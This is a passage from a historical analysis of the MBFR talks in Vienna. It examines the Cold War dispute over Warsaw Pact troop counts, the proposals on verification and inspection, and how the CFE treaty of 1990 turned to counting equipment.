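The Western figures were estimates, with a margin of error stated in 1973 as 10 percent for the Soviet forces and 15 percent for the East European ones. If all the errors ran in the same direction, they could total about 143,000 men.

The next table compares that estimate with the Eastern figures, in thousands of ground and air personnel. The Polish report calls the Soviet and Polish figures "previously agreed upon" but does not date them. The table uses them on the assumption that they were the ones behind the 1976 declaration. The figure for the other two countries is the declared total of 987,300 minus the Soviet and Polish figures.

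| | American estimate, 1973 | Eastern figure | Difference | Stated margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 520 | 467 | 53 | 52 |
| Poland | 280 | 216 | 64 | 42 |
| East Germany and Czechoslovakia | 330 | 305 | 25 | 49 |
| Total | 1,129 | 987 | 142 | 143 |

The Eastern total is almost exactly at the bottom of the American range. The 1973 estimate alone could not have ruled out the declaration, but for the declaration to be correct, the analysts must have always erred upwards, and by nearly the full margin overall.

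The East German and Czechoslovak figures are well within the margin, and their differences from the American estimates may be ordinary error. The Soviet figure is at the edge of the margin. The Polish figure is 23 percent below the American estimate, well outside the margin, so either the analysts were much less accurate about Poland than they believed, or the two sides were counting different people.

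By December 1976 the West had raised its estimate, and the combined difference was more than 172,000. Applying the old percentages to the higher estimate would add only a few thousand men to the margin of error. Errors in the Western figures could still explain the whole difference, but only if the analysts had also understated their margins. That is possible, since in 1973 they had just raised their estimate of Pact air personnel by 80 percent. Their earlier figure had therefore been wrong by far more than 15 percent, although it had understated the Pact's strength.

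The Polish report describes a training practice that could have led analysts to overcount soldiers. Almost all of Poland's non-commissioned officers and junior specialists went to school while they held posts in ordinary units, and about a third were at school at any time. An analyst who assumed that the units were nearly full and then added the students would have counted those men twice. The Soviet army trained a much larger share of its specialists inside their units, so double counting would have inflated the Polish estimate more than the Soviet one, which fits the table.

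Other details in the report suggest errors in the opposite direction. A Polish air defence missile battalion had 177 men in peacetime, while a similar Soviet one had 109. One type of radar had a crew of 15 in Poland and 8 to 10 in the Soviet Union. If analysts had used Soviet units as a model for Polish ones, they would have undercounted Polish personnel.

American estimates did not move towards the Eastern figures in later years. The analysts' total for the Pact's ground forces in January 1983 was 992,000, even after they had lowered their count for the Soviet divisions. This is weak evidence that the original estimate was sound. The analysts had good reason by then to look for an overcount and found only a small one, but they were using much the same methods and would have repeated any mistake in them.

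### Deliberate undercounting

The East had an obvious motive to declare too few soldiers, because it had always said that the two alliances were equal. Its declared total of 987,300 was only 5,500 above NATO's, and almost exactly matched the CIA's 1974 figure of 987,000 for NATO's ground and air forces.

That match is only weak evidence that the East invented its figures, because an honest count would also have produced it if the alliances really were about equal. The East also may not have known the CIA figure, since the West did not give estimates of air personnel in Vienna until December 1976. The ground figures are harder to explain as inventions. The West had said in 1973 that NATO had 777,000 ground troops, and a government inventing numbers to prove parity did not need to declare 28,000 more than that.

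Records that have become available since the end of the Cold War show more clearly how the East prepared its data. The most useful is the Polish report, which the CIA released in 2012. It covers a visit to Moscow by the Polish General Staff on 25 to 27 March 1980, three months before the data update. The Soviet General Staff presented draft figures for both the Soviet and the Polish forces, which the East would submit in Vienna. Moscow had therefore proposed the Polish number, rather than Poland simply counting its soldiers and submitting the total.

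The draft raised the Polish total from 215,900 to 228,900, entirely by adding a new category of troops that Poland had so far kept out of the talks. The Soviet officers said that it would be desirable for this category to contain 13,000 men, and then offered the aviation schools as an example of who those men could be. They seem to have started with the number and then looked for people to fill it, rather than counting the people in the schools.

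They also said that the new category must under no circumstances suggest that the Pact was disclosing numbers it had concealed, since that would justify Western charges of undercounting. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, thought giving that impression would be especially illogical while Soviet troops were leaving East Germany. The Poles were to present the men as a type of soldier that both sides had known about but the talks had not covered.

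This could be read as a confession, because if the numbers had been complete, there would have been no reason to fear that an addition would look like the disclosure of hidden troops. But the officers may have meant what they said about the category. If Poland had openly left territorial defence out of its figures and the West knew it, adding part of it would have changed the scope of the figures, and the West might still have presented that as an admission. The wording reaches English through a Polish summary of what Soviet officers said, so little more can be concluded from it.

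The draft Soviet figure fell by 21,500, from 466,800 to 445,300. Leonid Brezhnev had announced in October 1979 that the Soviet Union would withdraw up to 20,000 men from East Germany within a year, and the Soviet officers told the Poles in late March that the withdrawal was still in progress. But the new figures were supposed to describe 1 January. Unless most of the men had left by then, or Soviet units had shrunk for some other reason, Moscow was subtracting soldiers who were still there.

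This was still a draft, and the Polish side said that the new category needed more analysis and that it would consult the Ministry of Foreign Affairs before party and government leaders decided. The report does not show whether the East included the 13,000 men in June. It is good evidence that Soviet officers in 1980 considered how a number would affect the negotiations when they proposed it, but it does not show how they arrived at the 1976 figures.

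It also contains some evidence against simple fraud. Chervov told the Poles in a secret meeting that the deadlock was really caused by NATO's desire for military superiority and had little to do with the troop figures. He complained that accepting unequal cuts would indirectly confirm the Western claim that the Pact had understated its numbers. This was also the public Soviet position, and he may have seen no reason to be more candid with the Poles, but nothing he said suggests that the Soviet General Staff kept a second, larger set of totals for the same categories.

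The evidence from East German records is also mixed. Bluth, a professor of international studies, used them to study the Pact's policy on force reductions and concludes that the East tried to preserve its military advantages while limiting West Germany's forces. That suggests its leaders did not fully believe their claim of parity. But those advantages may not have been in manpower, since the Pact also had more tanks and shorter supply lines. Bluth also finds that Soviet military leaders thought the balance was shifting towards the West in the 1980s.

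One of the papers Bluth cites, from 1987, credited NATO with 71 combat-ready divisions and 76 independent brigades, and the Pact with 73 divisions and 16 brigades. After allowing for the smaller size of Pact divisions, the paper concluded that NATO was ahead by 50 percent. Bluth notes that its figures were quite different from those in other documents. The East seems to have chosen favourable measures even in its internal papers, which makes it harder to tell where deliberate deception began.

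For Poland, the most likely explanation is a combination of causes. The two sides differed on who counted as part of the army, American analysts may have counted some men in training twice, and by 1980 at least, the Soviet General Staff was willing to change whom it counted to produce a number it wanted. It is hard to say how much each cause contributed.

The Soviet part of the discrepancy is harder to explain, and it may have grown. The figure in the 1980 draft was 99,700, or 18 percent, below the American estimate for January 1983, although the dates do not match and the estimate may have been too high. Soviet forces in the area had no obvious counterpart to the Polish territorial defence, so a difference in who was counted is a less convincing explanation. There is also no document in which a Soviet official orders a false count or compares the declared total with a larger true one.

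There is therefore still no proof that Soviet troops were deliberately undercounted, or that the Western estimate was accurate. To settle the matter, a historian would need the personnel rolls of the Soviet units in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia for 1 January 1976, and the instructions given to the General Staff on which of those men to include.

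## Attempts to reach agreement without agreed figures

Since neither side could prove its count of the Pact's soldiers, the negotiators spent the last ten years of the talks looking for an agreement that would depend less on an agreed count. The West proposed smaller first cuts and asked for figures on fewer armies. In December 1985 it offered to sign without agreed figures, and the two sides then argued over inspection instead.

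### Whether a ceiling needs a starting count

A ceiling limits the number of troops a side has after its reductions. To reach the limit of 700,000 ground troops, the Pact would have had to remove 105,000 men by its own figures or 260,000 by Western figures, but once at that level it would have complied whichever figures were correct. The East could therefore argue that each side should make its cuts and then be held to the final level, regardless of its starting strength. Its draft treaty of June 1983 took this approach, requiring both alliances to come down to 700,000 ground and 200,000 air personnel within three years, with nearly all the verification beginning afterwards.

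The logic of doing without agreed starting figures is sound, but the parties would still have had to count the soldiers who remained after the reductions, which is no easier than counting them at the start. The same dispute would have returned a few years later, after NATO had cut its forces by some 91,500 soldiers.

Western governments also feared a treaty based on the Eastern figures. Observers could have watched the required 105,000 men leave and found no violation, even if undeclared troops had put the Pact over the limit from the first day. In April 1984 President Reagan said that the two sides could not agree on how many men each had to remove until they agreed on the totals (Reagan Library, 1984).

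The treaties the West had proposed needed an agreed starting count because they fixed the size of each cut in advance. Some other limits do not need one. If soldiers may enter an area only when an equal number leave, the total cannot rise, and no one needs to know what it is. Observers at fixed crossing points could have policed such a freeze on Soviet and American soldiers, who came into Central Europe from outside. But Poland could enlarge its army by calling up people already in the country, whom those observers would not have seen.

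A ceiling on a whole alliance's troops required a count, either before or after the cuts. A small Soviet withdrawal followed by a freeze on Soviet troops would have needed almost no counting, and the later proposals moved toward this approach.

### The smaller first step and the Eastern freeze

On 20 December 1979 the West proposed that the United States withdraw 13,000 ground troops and the Soviet Union 30,000. Both figures were less than half those it had suggested in 1973, but the ratio between them was about the same. According to Brady, two-thirds of the American troops would leave in units and the Soviet troops in three divisions. The two sides would need agreed figures only for American and Soviet ground troops. All the direct participants would still promise to negotiate a second phase, resolve the rest of the data discrepancy and reduce their forces to the common ceiling.

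Asking about only two armies helped by taking Poland out of the immediate argument. About 80,000 of the disputed soldiers were Polish, according to a 1983 congressional report cited by Bowman. But the same report put the Soviet share at about 50,000, the equivalent of more than four divisions. This was more than the proposed Soviet withdrawal. The West wanted a separate limit on the Soviet troops who stayed, and the two sides' figures for that limit would have differed by about 50,000.

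The East at first called the plan a step backwards, since the proposed American withdrawal had shrunk from 29,000 to 13,000 and the West had dropped weapons from its offer. On 10 July 1980 the East offered to withdraw 20,000 Soviet soldiers in exchange for the 13,000 Americans. The Soviet Union said it had just withdrawn 20,000 men from East Germany, so the East presented the exchange as 40,000 for 13,000. The West replied in October that it would consider the size of the withdrawals after the two sides had agreed on the main elements of a first phase, including data and verification.

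On 13 November 1980 the East proposed that each alliance freeze its total manpower for three years, using the figures already presented in Vienna. Its earlier freeze proposals would have bound each country separately. The Soviet ambassador said the new version would give both alliances "a certain elbow room". The West had long wanted a collective freeze between the two phases of cuts, so the sides now agreed on the idea but not on the number. By the Western count, the Pact already exceeded the Eastern figure and would have broken the freeze as soon as it began. Brady suspected that the offer was little more than a concession in principle, and that seems fair.

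### A treaty with blanks

In July 1982 the West returned to a single treaty that covered all the cuts. In the draft that NATO had prepared in June, the first annex has the two sides agree that the military personnel of each "amounted to" a certain number, but leaves a blank for the missing figure.

Within a year of the treaty's entry into force, the United States would withdraw 13,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union 30,000. Each alliance would then remove the rest of its excess in three equal stages, starting two, four and six years after entry into force. The table shows the resulting cuts in ground troops, based on the counts for January 1976, with the Western count of the Pact taken as 960,000.

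| Count in the blank | Total cut | First stage | Each later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pact, Western count (960,000) | 260,000 | 30,000 | 76,700 |
| Pact, Eastern count (805,000) | 105,000 | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| NATO (791,500) | 91,500 | 13,000 | 26,200 |

Under the same treaty wording, the East's cuts after the first year would have been slightly smaller than NATO's on Eastern figures and almost three times as large as NATO's on Western figures.

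The draft also specified that the limits would cover full-time, active-duty ground and air personnel, but not sailors, civilians, reservists or the armed, uniformed members of other organisations. This definition excluded most border guards and internal security troops but did not settle disputed cases such as the students at Polish aviation schools.

No later stage would begin until each side was satisfied that the other had made its previous cuts and was within its interim limits. A commission would handle complaints, and if it failed to resolve one quickly, either side could suspend further cuts. These rules protected the West against the worst consequences of a false count. They also gave the East a reason for caution, since the West could stop the process whenever its estimates differed from the Eastern declarations, as they had for years.

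### What the associated measures could detect

The West's plans of 1979 and 1982 included "associated measures", the talks' term for verification and for steps to make a surprise attack harder. The East had argued in 1973 that satellites were enough for verification and that anything more was an excuse for spying. Western negotiators answered that bad weather blocked satellites' view.

| Measure | What it involved | What it could show | What it would probably miss |
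|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Visits to units in the reduction area, 18 a year in the Western package | How a unit was organised, and whether an announced cut had happened | The exact number of men |
| Entry and exit points | Fixed crossing points with observers from the other side | Soviet units arriving or leaving | Growth in armies recruited inside the area |
| Information exchange | Regular lists of units and their strength | Conflicts between the lists and other evidence | Men or units left off the lists, unless other evidence revealed them |
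| Notice of movements into the area | Advance warning of arriving ground troops | Unannounced arrivals of large units | Small groups who joined existing units |
| Notice of activity outside garrisons | Advance warning, with observers present | Preparations for an attack | The total number of soldiers |
| Non-interference with satellites | A promise not to obstruct them | Large units and their equipment | How many men were in the barracks |

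The West wanted notification and observation of out-of-garrison activity to extend well beyond the reduction area, including into much of the western Soviet Union. The East objected that the delegations had settled the boundaries before the formal talks began. Brady calls this perhaps the most controversial part of the package, although it had little to do with counting soldiers in Central Europe.

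In August 1983, Hill (1983, *MBFR Options*) sent the fullest American assessment of these measures to William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, as an annex to an interagency paper on the next Western move. American intelligence still inferred the number of Pact soldiers from the units it could identify, so it could easily see a change in numbers only if the change also affected the units.

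With the associated measures in place, the analysts expected to confirm the withdrawal of large Soviet combat units promptly and with high confidence. They had only moderate confidence that they could confirm that East European armies had disbanded units at home, and their confidence depended on whether those armies also removed, stored or scrapped the equipment. They had low confidence that they could tell if an army discharged men who did not belong to an identifiable unit.

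Monitoring a ceiling afterwards was harder still. According to the interagency paper, American intelligence had low confidence that it could promptly detect a breach of up to "several tens of thousands" of men if nothing else changed. The Soviet Union could have spread extra soldiers among units already in place. Even a large increase of this kind might have taken months to prove, and increases in the East European armies could have been harder to find than Soviet ones.

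Inspections and information exchange would have improved the estimates only modestly. Analysts would still have had low confidence in their figures for the non-combat forces, which made up about a quarter of the Pact's ground troops. That was some 240,000 men by the Western count, more than the whole data discrepancy. Inspectors could have shown how rear service units worked, some of which American intelligence could not see. But according to the annex, they would probably not have counted everyone, because a full count would have required more intrusion than either side was likely to accept on its own territory.

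The analysts thought information exchange was potentially the most useful of the cooperative measures. Each year, for example, the East would have listed its units and their strength down to a low level. The West could then have used inspectors and satellites to test specific claims, and would have had what the annex calls "a baseline" for complaints. The verification package therefore included a starting count that the treaty itself lacked.

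The assessment was more reassuring about military danger, because the analysts had high confidence that they would promptly detect any change in units large enough to threaten NATO. An extra 20,000 men scattered among depots would have broken a treaty that set a numerical limit, even though they would not have won a war. A government that suspected such a breach would also have needed evidence it could show to others. The CIA's background note on the talks called proving non-compliance more important than detecting it.

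### Trading data for inspection, 1983

The American review behind Hill's paper began on 18 May 1983, when the National Security Council considered whether to keep insisting that the two sides agree on figures before signing. Reagan authorised a private approach to Moscow. In mid-June, American officials told the Soviets that Washington could be flexible about when the two sides agreed on data. In return, the East would have to accept the whole Western verification package, make large, unequal cuts to reach parity, and agree on figures at a later stage.

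Moscow replied in mid-July that these conditions would only prolong the deadlock. It was still willing to consider more verification than it had offered, as long as verification did not become an end in itself.

The East had set out its offer so far in its draft treaty of 23 June, which included some form of on-site inspection, permanent crossing points with observers, a continuing exchange of information and a joint commission. Hill's paper accepts that these measures were more intrusive than anything the East had agreed to before, but objects that all but one, a voluntary invitation to watch the largest contingents leave, would start only after the cuts were complete. NATO would therefore have had to finish its own reductions before it could properly check the Pact's.

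The interagency group gave Reagan three choices. He could keep the demand for prior agreement on figures and be more flexible on other matters, such as armaments. He could sign a treaty first, send inspectors to sample Pact units, and allow cuts only if this produced agreed figures. Or he could begin with a verified withdrawal of 13,000 American and 30,000 Soviet troops, followed by a temporary freeze during which the two sides would agree on the data.

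Morton Abramowitz, the American ambassador to the talks, and the West German government each proposed a version of the plan to withdraw troops before agreeing on figures. Britain preferred the existing position but also drew up a version, with larger withdrawals of 25,000 American and 60,000 Soviet troops. Moscow would have found the British version hard to accept because it used the Western figures to limit the troops who remained.

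The paper suggested that, under the plan to inspect before any cuts, the East might quietly remove its surplus soldiers before the inspectors arrived, and so bring "reality into line with its claims". This was attractive because it would have let the East correct any undercount without admitting to it. But the officials expected Moscow to dismiss the plan as another attempt to prove the Western figures.

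Withdrawing first had a different risk. If the two sides then failed to agree on data, domestic politics might make it impossible to send the 13,000 Americans back to Europe. The officials also warned that the Soviets could treat a Western offer to postpone the data issue as settled and give nothing in return.

### The proposals of 1984 and 1985

In April 1984 the West still wanted agreement on Eastern troop levels before signature, but it tried to make that agreement easier to reach. According to another Reagan statement (Reagan Library, 1984), the two sides would first count only their "most highly structured and visible forces", where their figures were already closest.

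The focus on combat units matched the strengths of American intelligence. Reagan's remark that the figures were closest for these units also supports the view that most of the discrepancy lay outside them, as the Polish report of 1980 seemed to show. But the common ceiling would have covered every soldier, so the two sides would still have had to deal with the depots, schools and headquarters at some point.

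The East showed little interest. A British minister told Parliament in July that its response had been "disappointingly negative" (Hansard, 1984). In September Reagan complained in a statement that the Soviet Union and its allies had refused to discuss the proposal in detail (Reagan Library, 1984).

On 14 February 1985 the East proposed a limited agreement with modest American and Soviet withdrawals, no prior agreement on data, and a temporary promise not to increase forces. The West accepted this general framework on 5 December. Reagan's statement that day, in the Reagan Library (1985), gives the main terms:

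- The United States would withdraw 5,000 ground troops and the Soviet Union 11,500.
- Both alliances would then promise not to increase their forces in the area for three years.
- The West would no longer insist on agreed Eastern troop levels before signature, or on settling every later step towards parity in advance.
- The two sides would have to agree on all the verification measures before they signed.

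The proposed Soviet withdrawal was a sixth of what the West had asked for in 1973. James adds that 90 percent of the men would leave in whole battalions or regiments, but they could come from support units and leave their equipment behind.

The West asked for more verification. After the withdrawals, the two sides would exchange data on their remaining forces down to battalion level, including the location of each battalion's barracks. The Los Angeles Times' *West Proposes Military Pullback for Central Europe* reported that each side could then make 30 automatic inspections a year, up from 18 in the earlier package.

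These inspections would have covered only a small sample. If the Pact's ground troops lived in barracks of 500 men each, the Western count implied about 1,900 sites, and 30 visits a year would have reached fewer than 2 percent of them. Inspectors might still have noticed a pattern, even without an exact count, if the East had understated every unit by the same proportion, because each barracks would have housed about 119 men for every 100 declared. But if the missing men were in units that the East had left off the list, visits to the listed barracks would not have found them.

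Another difficulty was that a cut of 11,500 men would have been within the margin of error of American estimates. Analysts doubted that they could promptly detect a change of even several tens of thousands. Observers could have watched the men leave through the crossing points, but if the Soviet Union had later brought the same number back in small groups by other routes, the West might not have noticed during the three years of the promise.

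### From data to inspection

The first Soviet reaction was encouraging. In January 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, said that an agreement in Vienna was beginning to emerge, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna*. The East presented a new draft on 20 February. Two weeks later Sir Geoffrey Howe, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that the draft's verification terms went back to inadequate proposals "almost three years" old (Hansard, 1986), presumably those of June 1983. In May the White House called these proposals "shopworn" in a statement (Reagan Library, 1986).

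These are Western descriptions of an Eastern text, and both governments wanted to show that the East was to blame, but a Soviet statement supports the main point. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that in January 1987 the Soviet ambassador, Valerian Mikhailov, dismissed the Western proposal as meaningless and asked for a "simple agreement" to cut troops without verification measures. By then the two sides disagreed little about the size of the first cut. NZPA-Reuter's *West unsure of what to make of pact offer* had reported in June 1986 that it would involve fewer than 20,000 American and Soviet soldiers in total.

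In 1985 the West dropped its demand that both sides accept one set of figures before signing. It asked instead for figures by battalion, with addresses and 30 inspections a year. Much of the data dispute continued as a dispute about inspection. The East had already refused to give figures by division because it saw the request as intelligence gathering, and any Eastern general who had objected to that request had more reason to object to the new one.

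The concession still mattered, because the East could have signed without admitting that its earlier totals were wrong, and the first withdrawals would have gone ahead before any argument about the new figures. James thinks the West gave away too much. He argues that it lost any hope of unequal cuts leading to parity, and that the East took the concession without giving anything in return and began to gradually weaken the verification package, much as the officials of 1983 had feared. He may exaggerate the loss, because the West had gained nothing from demanding prior agreement in the previous nine years.

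### Why the talks failed

When Howe announced the December 1985 proposal to Parliament, he called prior agreement on data "the principal stumbling block" of the talks (Hansard (1985)). The evidence mostly supports him on the full treaty, with its ceiling of 700,000. By 1980 the two sides had agreed on the ceiling, put off the question of weapons, and moved closer on national limits. If the West had believed the Eastern count, the two alliances would have faced cuts of nearly equal size. They would still have had to agree on verification, but with far less to verify and less reason for suspicion.

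The dispute over troop counts made it hard for either side to concede. The East would have had to withdraw more than 150,000 soldiers whom its own declarations did not include, while the West would have had to accept a treaty that its own intelligence agencies believed the East was violating.

The other explanation is that the dispute suited governments that did not much want a treaty. Hill's paper provides some of the best evidence for this on the Western side. One danger of progress it lists is that even a partial agreement would increase the pressure on Western defence budgets and plans for new weapons. It also says that signs of progress could encourage Congress and the European parliaments to keep forces at their current size until the two sides reached a deal. American officials thus saw advantages in appearing to make progress but disadvantages in an actual treaty. The same argument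 for delay had helped bring the West to Vienna.

Much of the 1983 paper is about appearances. West Germany wanted a new proposal that year partly because American nuclear missiles were about to arrive there and it needed to show voters that it was serious about arms control. The officials judged one option by whether it would put the Soviets "on the defensive". James goes further, arguing that force reductions were never the real Western aim. He cites Kissinger's memoirs and American studies that found NATO needed more conventional forces. James opposed the talks, so he had reason to stress this, but the 1983 paper makes his claim more plausible.

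NATO governments did not all want the same thing, however. West Germany was having trouble finding enough recruits for its army, and American officials expected this to make it keener on cuts. Britain argued that the larger withdrawals of American and Soviet troops it proposed would be worthwhile even if nothing followed. The American concern about verification was genuine. The secret annex gave, if anything, a more pessimistic assessment than the public statements of how well anyone could count soldiers.

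The Soviet Union had little reason to hurry either. Bluth concluded from the East German files that the Pact wanted to keep its own advantages and restrain West Germany, which helps to explain why the 1985 offer had limited appeal. The no-increase promise applied to each alliance as a whole, with separate promises only for American and Soviet forces, so West Germany could have enlarged its army if an ally reduced its own. The Pact would also have had to open its barracks to 30 inspections a year in return for the withdrawal of 5,000 American troops.

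In September 1986, at a separate conference in Stockholm, Moscow accepted on-site inspection of large military exercises on its own territory, with no right of refusal. The Federation of American Scientists describes this as the first multinational agreement in which Moscow did so. Although this was a concession, inspectors at an exercise learn much less about an army's peacetime strength than inspectors who visit barracks with a list. In Vienna four months later, Mikhailov was still asking for no verification measures at all. In June 1986 the Pact had proposed much larger cuts across Europe and offered to discuss them in a new forum, which suggests that Moscow had lost interest in the Vienna talks.

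The data dispute was probably enough to prevent the large treaty, whatever the governments wanted. It explains less well why they failed to agree to withdraw 16,500 men after the West stopped insisting on agreed figures first. A cut that small carried almost no military risk for either side, but it offered very little in return for the inspections the West required, and neither side would give up its position on inspection to get it.

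## What the figures of 1988–1989 and the next treaty showed

On 30 January 1989, three days before the Vienna talks ended, the Warsaw Pact published a detailed count of its forces in Europe for the first time. NATO had published its own estimates the previous November. The two sets of figures disagreed widely, yet in November 1990 most of the same governments signed a treaty with binding limits on tanks and other weapons. Limiting weapons instead of soldiers may have made agreement possible, but Soviet policy had also changed by then, and it is not clear which change mattered more.

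### Two counts of the same armies

The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* printed both sets of figures. Bulgaria's ambassador, Strezov, circulated the Pact's full tables for 1 July 1988 at the United Nations in his *Letter Dated 6 February 1989* to the Secretary-General.

| | NATO's figures, November 1988 | Pact's figures, January 1989 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pact personnel | 3,090,000 | 3,573,100 | 483,100 |
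| NATO personnel | 2,213,593 | 3,660,200 | 1,446,607 |
| Pact tanks | 51,500 | 59,470 | 7,970 |
| NATO tanks | 16,424 | 30,690 | 14,266 |

The Pact declared about 8,000 more tanks of its own than NATO had estimated, after a decade in which the West had accused it of declaring too few soldiers. The two sides used different counting rules, so the gap does not show that NATO had missed 8,000 tanks. The Pact included tanks of every type, even those in depots, while NATO counted only main battle tanks and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*, left out stored weapons because it could not count the Pact's.

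These rules also explain part of the wider disagreement over NATO's tanks, which the Pact put 87 percent above NATO's own figure. Each side chose rules that suited its case. NATO counted guns of 100 millimetres and above, while the Pact counted those of 75 millimetres and above, and NATO had many guns between those sizes.

The Pact's defence ministers said that their figures proved "rough parity". The parity in personnel depended on counting sailors, since the tables gave NATO 685,000 and the Pact 338,000. Without the navies, the Pact had 260,000 more personnel than NATO by its own count. American officials also objected that the Pact had credited NATO with American forces with missions outside Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*.

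It is hard to tell whether the Pact had declared more or fewer soldiers than NATO expected. The newspaper reported in January that NATO's total excluded both air force and naval personnel. Without these groups, the Pact's total falls to 2,810,000, or 280,000 below NATO's estimate. But the November report mentioned only the exclusion of naval forces. If NATO had counted air force personnel, the comparable Pact figure is 3,235,100, or 145,000 above the estimate. The Pact had also left out construction troops, whom the West had counted in Vienna.

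Western sources agreed much more closely on tanks than on troops. The International Institute for Strategic Studies estimated that the Pact had 53,000 main battle tanks in 1988, within 3 percent of NATO's estimate. But its estimate of Pact troops, 2.14 million, was almost a million lower than NATO's and slightly below its own figure for NATO troops. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between the two estimates, but they had also caused much of the data dispute in Vienna.

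Neither publication can settle the Vienna dispute, because both covered Europe from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. The Soviet total of 2,458,000 included men in the western Soviet Union and in three fleets, and the tables did not show how many of the total were in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia.

Poland comes closer to a test because it lay wholly inside the old reduction area. The Pact's tables gave it 347,000 men, or about 325,000 without its navy. Before 1980 the East had used 215,900 in Vienna. The Polish forces may have grown in the meantime, and the new total included territorial defence and central organisations in full. Even so, the difference of 109,000 supports the view that the Vienna figure left out many people whom Poland regarded as part of its armed forces, though it does not show whether Poland had been entitled to leave them out.

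### Why the new talks counted equipment

The negotiations on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) opened in Vienna on 9 March 1989. NATO wanted to limit tanks, artillery and armoured troop carriers, which it had described in December 1988 as the weapons most capable of "seizing and holding territory". Troop numbers were a poor guide to that capability. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* said equipment was also easier to verify.

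The choice also made the disagreement over data less important, because both sides' tank counts implied far larger cuts by the East. By the Eastern count of soldiers in 1976, the Pact had almost none of the lead that the West wanted to eliminate. In 1989, however, the Pact admitted to having nearly twice as many tanks as NATO. The newspaper calculated that if both sides came down to 95 percent of NATO's level, the Pact would have to remove 44 tanks for each NATO tank on NATO's figures, and 20 on its own figures.

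A fixed ceiling also meant that NATO had no reason to dispute the Pact's tank figure before signing. NATO's opening proposal allowed each side 20,000 tanks, including stored ones. By declaring 59,470, the Pact had accepted that it would need to remove 39,470, about 8,000 more than NATO's estimate implied.

The governments did not wait for an agreed baseline. The Pact's ministers said that they did not intend all their figures as starting points for negotiation, and Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, warned that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics." A European diplomat in Moscow said that NATO had also lost interest in a statistical baseline and now cared more about the limits and how to verify them. In November 1989 a British minister told Parliament that NATO had proposed a formal data exchange as part of the treaty but that none had yet taken place (Hansard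 1989).

Twenty-two states signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. It allowed each of two groups of states, in effect the old alliances, to keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The states exchanged their figures on the day they signed.

### From a total to a place

Each state had to list its equipment by unit, down to regiments and independent battalions, and give each unit's location and place in the chain of command. It had to update the list every year. The treaty gave the other states a way to test the list, and receiving it did not mean they agreed with it.

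A Senate committee's report, which the Federation of American Scientists published in part as *Inspections and Verification*, explains the system. Every declared regiment, air wing, storage area and similar site was an "object of verification". The more of these a state declared, the more inspections it had to accept:

- In the first 120 days, inspections equal to 20 percent of its objects.
- In each of the next three years, while states reduced their equipment, 10 percent.
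- In the 120 days after the reductions, 20 percent again.
- In every later year, 15 percent.

A state could not refuse these visits. Suppose it declares 40 tanks at a regiment's barracks and inspectors count 46. They have found a discrepancy at a named place without needing to know how many tanks the state has in all. In the last years of the Vienna talks, the West had wanted much the same arrangement for battalions of soldiers. But a missing soldier might be on leave, on a course or in hospital, so a count of the men present would have been harder to compare with the list.

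To check for equipment hidden elsewhere, states could request a smaller number of "challenge inspections" at undeclared places. A state could refuse such an inspection, but it then had to provide reasonable assurance that the place held no equipment limited by the treaty. Inspectors could also watch all the required destruction and record serial numbers.

American intelligence agencies told senators that the treaty was "effectively verifiable". Major General Robert Parker, who ran the American inspection agency, said of his work, "I actually count." These statements sound far more confident than the 1983 American assessment on monitoring a limit on soldiers.

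Part of the difference between the two assessments comes from the standards they used. In another part of the report, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, the committee gave 20,000 illegal items as an example of a large violation. That was enough for some 25 divisions and equal to a quarter of everything NATO could keep. The agencies had high confidence that they would detect a large-scale scheme, but the committee accepted that a precise count was impossible. In 1983 analysts had also been confident that they would detect any change in Pact units large enough to threaten NATO. Equipment was easier to verify, but the improvement was smaller than it appears from the two assessments.

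### The equipment Moscow left out

The first exchange of data immediately caused a dispute. The Soviet Union had left more than 6,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns out of its total because they belonged to organisations that, in its view, the treaty did not cover. These organisations included the naval infantry, coastal defence, civil defence and the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated its land-based nuclear missiles. In February 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to count some of the equipment but still left out almost 5,500 items.

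The Soviet military had recently transferred three army divisions to naval and coastal forces and argued that their weapons no longer counted. Pentagon officials called this "plain old chiseling", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Tally of Weapons in Europe Questioned; Pact May Be in Danger*. Other American officials thought that Moscow wanted to bring navies into the next negotiation because the West had kept them out of this one. They also thought it wanted to keep as many weapons as it could after losing its allies' territory as a buffer.

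The dispute resembled the earlier one over soldiers. In 1973 American analysts had struggled to decide whether Polish air defence crews belonged to the army, and now the question was whether tanks in coastal defence units belonged to the ground forces. Tanks are easier to recognise than soldiers, but this did not help, because everyone already agreed that they were tanks.

The two sides also disagreed over quantity, but the gap soon narrowed. Western governments had suspected that 20,000 to 40,000 items were missing from the Soviet data. According to a history of the treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists, new American estimates in January 1991 put the discrepancy at only 2,000 to 3,000. In October 1990 Shevardnadze had sent Washington a letter showing how much equipment had left the area since July 1988. Its starting figure for Soviet tanks, 41,580, was the one the Pact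 had published in January 1989. In the MBFR talks in Vienna, by contrast, the two sides' counts of Eastern soldiers had not come closer in more than four years of discussion.

The Soviet Union had moved much of the equipment east before the treaty was signed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) lists 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured vehicles and 25,000 pieces of artillery moved beyond the Urals between January 1989 and the signing. The treaty did not apply there, so Moscow could remove these weapons from the count without destroying them. Equipment was easier to count than troops, but the totals still depended on where the treaty applied. Moscow promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 pieces of artillery from all its holdings beyond the Urals, and not to store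 the weapons it had moved there in ready-made sets for military formations.

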